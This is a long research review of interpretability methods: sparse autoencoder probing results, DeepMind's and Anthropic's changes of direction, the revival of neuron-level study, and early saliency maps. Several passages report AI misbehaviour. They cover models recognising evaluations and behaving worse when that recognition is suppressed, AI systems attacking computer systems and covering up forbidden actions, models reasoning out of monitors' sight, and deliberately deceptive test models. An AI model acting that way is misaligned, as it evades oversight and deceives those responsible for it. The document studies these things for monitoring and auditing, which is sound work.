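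The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to improve the data for both methods. One of the SAE features that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless collection contained questions, while the harmful one contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team removed formatting differences like this before the final comparison. Without the SAEs, the dense probe might have learned these differences and done worse on new data.

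The baseline's score was also so close to perfect that an SAE probe could not have clearly beaten it. Nanda said he would have been content with an SAE probe that came close, but the size of the gap bothered him. The task was still a poor test of any advantages SAE probes might have over simpler methods.

### More than a hundred datasets

A larger study appeared at about the same time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tested four situations in which they thought SAEs might help:

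- scarce data, with as few as two training examples
- unbalanced data, with as little as 5% of the examples in one class
- wrong labels, on up to half of the training examples
- shifted data, such as test examples in another language

For the first two situations, they asked whether SAE probes would help a hypothetical researcher who already had five ordinary methods. For each task, the researcher picks the method that scores best on validation data and then uses it on the test data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data.

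With plenty of balanced data, the researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and got slightly worse results on average. In the harder situations, the researcher picked SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but average results still did not improve. For tests with wrong labels or shifted data, where validation scores are unreliable, Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one, and the SAE probe again did no better overall.

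A feature's description can be readable but misleading. One feature that responded to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature tracked the English words rather than the concept a reader would expect from its description.

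An earlier study from Anthropic had found that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting requests related to the misuse of biology. That study used a single dataset and let the SAE probe use the whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the SAE probe's win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the ordinary probe a good way to use the whole prompt, the SAE probe's win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of its apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

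SAEs also seemed good at finding flaws in datasets. One feature led the researchers to sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly labelled as correct, and a vote by three language models suggested that about 25% of the dataset's labels were wrong. But an ordinary probe found similar sentences. In another dataset, an SAE feature revealed that text written by AI tended to end with a full stop and human text with a space. The ordinary probe could have revealed this too, because it responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on a large collection of text.

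Results on other tasks were similar. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Farrell and colleagues, in which adjusting SAE features worked less well than existing methods for making a model forget knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Smith and colleagues also cite negative results from Wu and colleagues on steering (changing a model's activations to alter its behaviour) and from Apollo Research on detecting deception.

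The results were only partly independent. The harmful-intent test and the main experiments on the 113 datasets both used versions of Gemma 2 9B, the same layer of the model, and SAEs from the same public collection. The two studies also shared authors, including Nanda, and another member of the DeepMind team worked on the study of forgetting. A shared flaw could therefore have affected several results. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on a Llama model with SAEs from a different collection. The DeepMind researchers had also spent much of 2024 working on SAEs, so they had little reason to want SAEs to fail.

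### Why the team moved on

Smith and colleagues said the harmful-intent result was disheartening but not enough to make them pivot, and they disagreed among themselves about how much weight it deserved. Nanda said he changed his mind because several attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had turned out to have many flaws, and the few practical successes were mostly narrow, contrived or limited to discovery.

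One flaw of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some examples because a more specific feature activates instead. Another is composition, in which an SAE merges separate concepts into one feature. SAEs also missed some concepts altogether, and some features did not activate on text that matched their descriptions.

Bayes' rule supports adding up weak evidence in this way. Suppose a direction has a 50% chance of being good, and each failed task has a likelihood ratio of 0.8. One failure lowers the chance only to 44%, but five independent failures lower it to 25%. Failures that share models, SAEs and authors are not fully independent, so five of them would lower it less. The scarcity of successes is further evidence against SAEs. Many people had been looking for tasks on which SAEs would win, and the team argued that such tasks should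 not have been so hard to find if SAEs were a major advance.

The team said it could imagine returning to SAEs if it had a particularly important and tractable idea, or if someone made significant progress on the core flaws. This makes the decision closer to a pause than a final abandonment, but the conditions are vague. The team did not say which flaw mattered most or how much progress would be enough, so two members could disagree about whether a new result justified returning.

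It did advise people who kept working on SAEs to spend much less effort on reconstruction scores and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks, or on making acceptable SAEs cheaper to train. It named Matryoshka SAEs as a promising example, a small change to the training method that had reduced absorption and composition. The team itself moved to other interpretability work, including comparing versions of a model and studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive.

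### What a lost comparison counts against

Sam Marks and Neel Nanda then debated what the results meant. Marks argued that the probing experiments tested a different claim from the one that had made SAEs exciting. In his view, they tested whether a classifier performs better on new data when it relies on a few sensible concepts, which could be false even if the SAE were perfect. He valued the experiments but thought interpretability was never likely to help much with the task the DeepMind team had chosen.

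Nanda replied that if usefulness is the reason for working on SAEs, they need to be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He thought the gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, whatever the cause.

Marks accepted much of Nanda's wider evidence but sorted it differently.

| Result | What Marks thinks it mainly counts against |
|---|---|
| SAEs rebuild activations badly or have unclear features | SAEs |
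| A linear probe finds the same faults in a dataset | SAEs, and in favour of other interpretability methods |
| Searching training data by meaning helps to uncover a model's hidden goal | Interpretability as a whole |
| A linear probe, used only as a classifier, beats an SAE probe | Interpretability as a whole |

The last row looks odd because a linear probe reads a model's internal activations. Marks's reason is that using a probe only to sort requests reveals nothing about how the model works. If the probe sorts them well enough, the task didn't require understanding the model.

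Marks also described a test he would consider fairer. In the Bias in Bios task, a classifier predicts people's professions from short biographies, but the training data make gender a misleading clue. Marks and colleagues had asked a person to identify SAE features related to gender and then removed those features from the classifier. This worked without labelled examples that separated gender from profession, which most other methods need. Deleting gendered words from the text, a simple baseline, was later found to work well too, which weakened the result. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected, but he still thought interpretability could solve harder versions in which nobody can remove the misleading clue by editing the text. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

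This disagreement affects what a team should do next. If SAEs are at fault, the team can move to another interpretability method. If simpler methods will usually be enough, a new interpretability method may have the same problem, and the team should consider leaving the field. If the task was badly chosen, the team should run a better test before changing direction. The harmful-intent test alone cannot show which of these is true. The flaws in the features are clearer evidence against SAEs in particular, since they do not depend on the task.

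Marks and the DeepMind team nevertheless both assumed that research that will eventually be useful should show some use early. The team reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. Marks thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and incomplete interpretability should be useful now. A researcher who expects a method to pay off only when it is nearly complete would reject this assumption. They would expect early practical tests to fail whether or not the direction is good, so for them the likelihood ratio of each failure is close to 1. But this belief also takes away their main way of finding out that the direction is bad.

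### The team's later account

In December 2025, Google DeepMind said that it had made significant tactical errors in its SAE research. The team felt that it had learned little from its first six months of work after *Towards monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. In that time, it had shown that SAEs worked on larger models and had improved reconstruction scores that it could not interpret.

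The team said it had learned far more from proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real goal, and doubted it could have reached any confident conclusion about SAEs without them. A proxy task can be useful even when the method performs poorly, because it can show that a specific prediction, such as better performance on new kinds of request, is false.

By then, SAEs had also disappointed in another comparison. Anthropic had tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour before release and found none, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a fixed pattern associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of harmful behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple technique. Google DeepMind admitted that in 2024 it would have expected them to make such a task easier.

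The account also mentions a counterexample, a study in which SAEs seemed better than the alternatives at detecting personal information in text, although they did worse when the data were only in English. Overall, Google DeepMind thought that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, and that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it instead. It had reduced its work on SAEs because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment, which is a weaker claim than saying they do not work.

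### New tests of the old scores

Later experiments gave researchers more reason to distrust the scores they had relied on in 2024. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which features are active, and a decoder, which stores the pattern that each feature adds to the reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares normal SAEs with versions in which one of these parts is wholly or partly random. If training finds the model's real concepts, the normal SAEs should score much higher.

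| Test | Normal SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of features, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to a model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random SAEs still had some training, which makes the result less damaging than it first looks. One version fixed the decoder and let the encoder learn, and another did the reverse. A third let each decoder pattern move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so a pattern that has moved that far can resemble a real concept quite closely. The experiment therefore shows that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found real concepts, because SAEs with random parts score nearly as well. It does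 not show that normal SAEs learn nothing.

The same study's tests on artificial data suggest that a small change in design can fix some failures. In the easiest version, 3,200 true features were equally common, and the researchers gave each SAE the correct number of features. One popular design, BatchTopK, closely matched only three of the 3,200. TopK, a similar design that keeps a fixed number of features active on every example, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in a real model, TopK recovered only 43%.

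Matryoshka SAEs, which the DeepMind team had named as an optimistic sign, did no better than most, finding almost none of the features in the easy version and fewer than a tenth in the harder one. Kantamneni and colleagues had also compared eight SAE designs as probes. Newer designs seemed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. By these measures, researchers had not yet made the progress on core flaws that might have brought the team back. Better designs may still have made SAEs more useful for discovery, which neither study measured well.

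### Work that continued

Other researchers kept using and changing SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes SAEs as a valuable tool and includes a new variant that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. SAEs remained most useful for discovery. Researchers had used them to find that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or thing, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

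Researchers also kept looking for unexpected concepts with methods other than SAEs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of features with ordinary sentences. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. AI agents that used the method to investigate a model with a deliberate flaw did better than the baselines.

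They could also succeed without seeing the flawed model's training data. That matters because searching that data was the simple method that had weakened the earlier evidence for SAEs in this kind of exercise. But the new method shares a weakness with SAEs, because its training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true explanations.

Kantamneni and Marks were both co-authors. After publishing the most extensive negative results on SAE probes, Kantamneni kept pursuing much the same goal by helping to develop another method. Some researchers have also gone back to studying individual neurons, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons could steer models about as well as methods that need training.

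### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had also moved away from its long-term programme, which had aimed to break models down into readable components and explain how the components interact. SAEs had therefore been central to it. Lindsey begins with different reasons from those behind DeepMind's decision 20 months earlier.

One reason is that people may be losing simpler ways to monitor models. Researchers can often catch a problem by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI had also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. This makes methods that read a model's internal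 activations more urgent.

Another is that AI systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. The team has put significant effort into these investigations and now concentrates on them and on monitoring, alongside basic research into how models think and generalise.

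These new needs raise the value of the alternative, but unlike failed tests, they don't lower the chance that the old direction will succeed. Counting Anthropic's decision as a second verdict against SAEs would therefore overstate the evidence against them. A team that left because of failed tests should wait for better results before returning, but one that left for urgent work could return once that work is done, even if the old method hasn't changed.

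Lindsey's first reason also affects the argument between Marks and Nanda. In the same discussion, a participant who agreed with much of Marks's case said that many questions about models could be answered without looking inside them, but that this might not last. If models write down less of their reasoning, interpretability will become more valuable even if its methods do not improve. A comparison that interpretability lost in 2025 could turn out differently in 2027 because the baseline has become worse. This would help SAEs where nobody has the labelled examples that a linear probe needs, but it would not help them compete with probes, which also read activations.

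### The timing of DeepMind's decision

The DeepMind team probably could have made its decision earlier. Linear probes were already a standard method, and the team could have run a smaller version of the harmful-intent test as soon as it had SAEs for a chat model. The comparison of eight designs showed no clear improvement in probing from the oldest to the newest, which weakens the objection that people could have blamed an early failure on immature SAEs. A test in early 2024 might therefore have given much the same result, and the team could have spent the rest of the year finding out why the SAEs had failed.

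An earlier test would not by itself have justified stopping work on SAEs sooner, because the team needed results on several tasks and few existed in early 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task and found only two, both from 2024. More realistically, the team could have gained by moving some effort from reconstruction scores to practical comparisons about a year sooner, while continuing to work on SAEs.

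Leaving in March 2025 was also less risky because Anthropic and others continued to work on SAEs. If SAEs had improved quickly, the DeepMind team would have seen the results and could have returned.

The clearest sign that stopping was a mistake would be an SAE that beats carefully built baselines on several important tasks, after researchers have put equal effort into both. The baselines should make many mistakes on at least some of those tasks, so that a better method has room to improve on them. The gain would also have to justify the cost of training the SAE. Success with natural language autoencoders would not be the same kind of evidence, because the team left SAEs partly to free people for other interpretability methods.

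An SAE could also become the best choice if the alternatives stop working. The team's conditions for returning to SAEs include a promising new idea and progress on the known flaws, but not a decline in the alternatives. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports about written reasoning give the team good reason to add that condition and to repeat its comparisons on newer models, especially for problems that nobody has labelled in advance.

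## Individual neurons: abandoned as a unit of study, then taken up again

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because researchers had given up on the simpler approach of studying a network's neurons one at a time. Neurons were the first parts of deep networks that researchers learned to interpret, and many seemed to match recognisable concepts. By 2023 much of the field considered neurons the wrong unit of study, but in late 2026 several teams published evidence that this judgement was at least partly mistaken.

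### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known evidence against neurons as a unit of study came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that early interpretability researchers used as their main test case. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who worked on the network at the time, recalls that almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

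In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit, a group of connected neurons, that seemed to explain such mixtures. The network detected cars in one layer, then appeared to spread this information across several neurons in the next layer that otherwise detected dogs. Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues published the circuit in *Zoom In* (2020). They thought later neurons could recover "car" from the combination of dog neurons, but they showed no other circuit of this kind.

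*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) developed the idea into a full theory. It showed that small artificial networks can learn to overlap their concepts when each concept is rare in the training data. This established that superposition was possible, but not that it was the reason neurons in real models were hard to read. The theory also had a discouraging consequence. If a network can overlap its concepts in many almost equally good ways, the particular mixture in one neuron reveals almost nothing, and researchers have to undo the overlap before they can study anything else.

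Two measurements in 2023 seemed to confirm the problem in language models. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a rater scored the neurons of a one-layer model out of 14 for interpretability. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project Cammarata had started used one language model to explain the neurons of another. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

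Shone and Dunlap list two further reasons why researchers stopped studying individual neurons. The way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, so it was unclear how to relate neurons in different layers. Recalling a single fact also seemed to involve many neurons, which suggested that researchers could not find or edit a fact by looking at neurons one at a time.

Anthropic had another argument that did not depend on superposition. Its researchers had tried to build models without superposition, in the extreme case by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons still responded to several things. A small calculation shows why. Suppose four equally common concepts, A to D, appear one at a time, and each predicts a different next word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. The model's prediction error is the negative logarithm of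 the probability it gave to the correct word.

- If the neuron turns on only for A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. The average error is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82.
- If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words. The average error is ln 2, or 0.69.

Training favours neurons that respond to two concepts because they lower the model's error. Anthropic concluded that changing a model's design would not be enough to make its neurons readable, and turned to sparse autoencoders.

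### A fairer comparison with sparse autoencoders

The case for returning to neurons began with work on circuits. Researchers generally believed that a circuit made of neurons would need far more parts than one made of SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this belief on a grammar task. For example, a language model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

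They estimated how much each neuron or feature contributed to this preference, and put the largest contributors in the circuit. They then held everything outside the circuit at its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit active − preference with nothing active) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing active)

A score of 1 means the circuit can do the task as well as the full model. They also ran the reverse test, disabling the circuit and leaving everything else active. The ideal score for that test is 0, because the rest of the model should not be able to do the task without the circuit.

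Arora and colleagues removed the neurons' disadvantage by making two changes. Each neuron in a layer produces an activation, and the layer then mixes these activations to form its output. Earlier comparisons had used the values in that output, each of which combines many neurons. Using the activations from before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second change was to replace the usual method of estimating contributions, which is noisy in deep models, with a more accurate one that needed one backward pass through the network instead of ten. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, and circuits made of neurons were about as small as those made of SAE features.

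Grammar is easy to study this way because the right answer depends on one simple property of the sentence. But Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require the model to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for the step from city to state and could change the model's answer by adjusting them.

### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

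The debate became public on 15 October 2026, when Cammarata, now at the AI startup Goodfire, published a 26,000-word essay. He calls it informal and a working hypothesis. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those who praised it.

Cammarata argues that he and his colleagues misread their own evidence. No later neuron in InceptionV1 uses the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car. He now sees that circuit as ordinary generalisation, and knows of no published second example with the right structure. He also explains the neuron that responded to cats and cars more simply, as detecting a V shape common to both.

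He then retrained InceptionV1 with improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training data the same. In the original, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99–100% were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, which larger versions split into neurons for particular kinds. This is evidence against the idea that small networks pack unrelated concepts together to save space, which would have made the smallest versions the hardest to interpret.

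For language models, Cammarata counts poles, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The two poles can have different jobs, so a neuron could have two jobs even if every pole had exactly one. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole.

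Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step was a small extension of the previous one, but the neuron's responses might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

This partly answers Anthropic's calculation, which shows that training can favour putting two concepts in one neuron but doesn't show which two. If training usually combines related concepts, a person can still make sense of the neuron.

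The 1.7% and 90% figures were measured differently. OpenAI scored whole neurons with an automatic measure, while Cammarata counts poles and allows related offshoots. He admits that his figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. The retraining result is stronger evidence, because the size and data stayed the same and the change was so large. But someone still has to judge whether a neuron is easy to interpret, and they may be more likely to see a pattern if they expect one.

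### Goodfire's technical study

Goodfire published a more formal study on 10 November, with Cammarata as one of its five authors. Tigges and colleagues set out three ways neurons could have turned out to be hopeless to study: they might have no identifiable roles, respond strongly to too many different things, or be impossible to describe precisely enough to predict.

Tigges and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few groups of neurons called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations each time the model ran, its prediction error rose by 2.9%. A neuron therefore seems to have most of its effect when it is strongly active, so researchers might not need to explain its many weak responses.

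To find each neuron's roles, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons had activated it and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

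AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

- Detection. A second AI read a description and predicted whether the neuron would activate on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation. An AI used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Switching the neuron off damages the model's predictions, and inserting the simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.
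- Writing new text. From the descriptions, an AI wrote passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is less impressive than it seems because a vague description can score well. Random text is usually not about ships, so "ships" could do well as a description of a neuron that responds only to the Titanic. Simulation is a harder test because it requires using the description to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token, but the 73% applies only where the neuron is highly active.

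### Tests on safety tasks

Two studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program followed on 23 November. In the first, Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

They found replies to all three reasons for leaving neurons. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it. The 1% figure is a weaker claim than Cammarata's because a neuron could still have different roles at different times.

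In their other study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful. For each task, an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons from an open model. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also done worse than trained classifiers.

Neurons have a different advantage, which is that they need neither labelled examples nor a second network. A team can therefore use them to look for a behaviour it has no examples of, which is also where SAEs seemed most promising. When researchers deliberately trained hidden behaviours into models, comparing each neuron before and after that training helped an auditor find the behaviours. Studying neurons also helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge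 seemed to hide it instead of removing it.

On this evidence, neurons are a cheap and useful tool. Someone who already has good labelled data should still train a classifier.

### What the critics dispute

*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on Cammarata's essay, reports several sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also thinks the essay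 uses the word "readable" too loosely.

All three responded in October, before the technical studies came out. Those studies partly address Potts's complaint about a hunch, because they tested specific predictions. They do much less to address Hilton's, because a researcher could have an accurate description of every neuron in a model and still not know how those neurons together produce a lie or a plan. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that his news was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

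*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives a sense of how large those combinations are. Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity, the share of neurons a model can do without, in only one model. The later study kept their limit of a 2.9% rise in prediction error and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many.

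| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The two studies measured different things, so these numbers don't necessarily conflict with the 200 neurons that were enough for Arora and colleagues. A circuit of 200 neurons can explain why a model prefers "have" to "has" while everything else stays at its average, whereas the 286,000 neurons preserve nearly all of the model's predictions about what comes next. Researchers may thus be able to explain one narrow choice with neurons long before they can explain everything a model does with a single token.

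The study does not show that any of those neurons is hard to interpret. A larger model may use more neurons simply because it draws on more knowledge. Testing the 90% figure requires judging the neurons themselves, which inneratom-ai has said it will do next.

It also found two reasons for caution about Goodfire's sparsity result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is active for every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. If the selection is made from all active neurons, staying within the same error limit requires keeping 12% of them.

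The other concern is that a router can make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly numbers to one expert, that expert's neurons will appear to specialise in numbers. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard grouping algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

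testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which text the researchers use. People want interpretability largely so that they can anticipate unexpected behaviour, so a description that works on ordinary text may fail when it is most needed. The essay proposes testing neurons on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on strings known to make models behave strangely, on the special instructions that developers give their models, and on jailbreaks. It also suggests a simple baseline, which is whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is more informative than just reading the prompt.

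This objection is hard to dismiss. Neurons were useful on harmful text and on models with hidden behaviours, which tested them somewhat beyond ordinary text. But a trained classifier usually detected harmful text better than neurons did, and Goodfire's 95% detection score is little evidence of how well detection would work on prompts designed to confuse a model.

### Neurons without superposition

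Even if Cammarata is right that superposition was the wrong explanation, neurons could still be hard to interpret. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024) had already warned that people were confusing superposition with polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several concepts. For example, a network with two neurons could store two concepts in perpendicular directions that each use both neurons. Each neuron would then respond to both concepts, even though the concepts don't overlap.

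Something like this may happen in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares the network's neurons with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand. This result covers only one old network, so it doesn't contradict the claim that newer designs have readable neurons, but it is a reason not to assume that neurons are the best unit in every network.

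Linsefors argues on separate grounds that superposition does exist in language models, but not in the neurons. The argument concerns models that are close to full capacity, since a model with room to spare has no need to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons:

1. Overlap produces noise. In the earlier example with three concepts and two neurons, the tests for the two absent concepts gave −½ instead of 0. If every part of a model had errors like this, there would be too much interference for it to work well.
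2. The channel that carries information between layers needs compression much more than the neurons do, because all the layers share it.
3. A model could try to correct the errors, but this would probably take more capacity than the overlap saved.
4. A Goodfire method for dividing a model's weights into working parts found fewer active parts than there are neurons. If neurons were storing extra concepts, one would expect more.

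The first three reasons are mostly theoretical, and the last relies on a method that could miss parts. But the view would explain why individual neurons can be readable even though researchers have good reasons to expect overlap somewhere. It would also mean that teams still need SAEs, or something similar, to read the channel between layers, so evidence for neurons would not count against every use of SAEs.

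### Why the judgement changed

There are four plausible explanations for the reversal: the original examples were too few, the tools were too weak, the models have changed, and AI agents have made experiments easier to run. All four could be true, but researchers could have known about only some of them when they stopped studying individual neurons.

The shortage of examples was visible from the start. *Zoom In* showed only one circuit of the kind that superposition predicts. The researchers had access to the whole network, so they could have checked whether any later neuron took input from the neurons where the feature was supposedly hidden, and looked for a second case before treating the first as typical. The lack of these checks helps explain why the theory spread, but not why neurons did so badly in 2023, when the measurements no longer depended on a few chosen examples.

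Weak tools explain more of those low scores. Descriptions in earlier work mostly covered what activates a neuron and ignored its effect on the output. Cammarata describes a tool that used only the preceding text and so assigned unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron, which was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel also looks incoherent until someone examines its output. If both 2023 measurements ignored neurons' effects on the output, they were not independent evidence, and the second should have lowered confidence in neurons as a unit of study by less than the first.

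Researchers could have fixed some of these faults at the time. Measuring activations before the mixing instead of after it required no new technique, and that choice alone changed the size of circuits by a factor of 100. The better method for estimating contributions came later, as did language models good enough to write more accurate descriptions.

The best evidence that models have changed is Cammarata's retraining of the original InceptionV1 design. Its deep layers were still messy, although he could follow the worst neurons as they came to respond to related things. The early researchers were therefore right that those neurons were hard to read, but probably wrong about the cause. In language models, the effects of better tools and better models are harder to separate, because Anthropic studied a one-layer model in 2023 and the recent studies use much larger and newer ones. Scoring the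 one-layer model's neurons with the new tools would help separate the two effects.

The later models did not exist in 2023, so nobody could have tested them then. InceptionV1, however, dates from 2014, and some of the relevant improvements may already have been available by 2020. But researchers would have had to guess that changes meant to help a network learn would also make its neurons readable.

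Of the explanations for the return to individual neurons, researchers could least have anticipated how inexpensive experiments would become. The *Neuron Persona Library* shows how large such experiments now are. It pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model who it was each time. An AI judge sorted the replies, and in 34,220 of 884,736 cases, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron made it say that it was a smallpox virus. The experiment used a single prompt, and no human checked the judge's labels. About a third of the replies under strong pushes also changed when the prompts were simply batched differently, so the results are better used as leads for further study than as findings.

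Agents probably did not cause the reversal by themselves. Arora and colleagues' main comparison relied on a better choice of measurement, and a person could have checked the original circuit by hand. Agents have made it practical to study hundreds of thousands of neurons, which also makes it easier to find a convincing story for a neuron that has no clear role. Testing random combinations of neurons in the same way, as Tigges and colleagues did in part of their study, helps guard against this.

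Researchers in 2023 had good reason to move most of their effort away from neurons, since the scores were very low and SAEs were new and promising. They had less reason to treat the question as closed. A few people kept working on neurons, and Tigges and colleagues cite studies from 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025. Repeating the 2023 measurements on each new generation of models would have taken the field little extra effort, and researchers might have noticed sooner that the old scores no longer applied.

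## Four earlier interpretability methods that met damaging criticism

Research on neurons and sparse autoencoders is recent enough that opinion on both may change again. Saliency maps, attention weights, influence functions and linear probes are older and have had more time to recover from bad results. Tests published between 2018 and 2020 cast doubt on how people were using each of these four methods. All four are still in use, mostly for more modest purposes.

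### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, usually an image, that matter most to a model's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score for an answer such as "bird" would change if a pixel changed slightly:

saliency of a pixel = ∂(score for "bird") / ∂(pixel)

Researchers developed many variants, often guided by how convincing the maps looked. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

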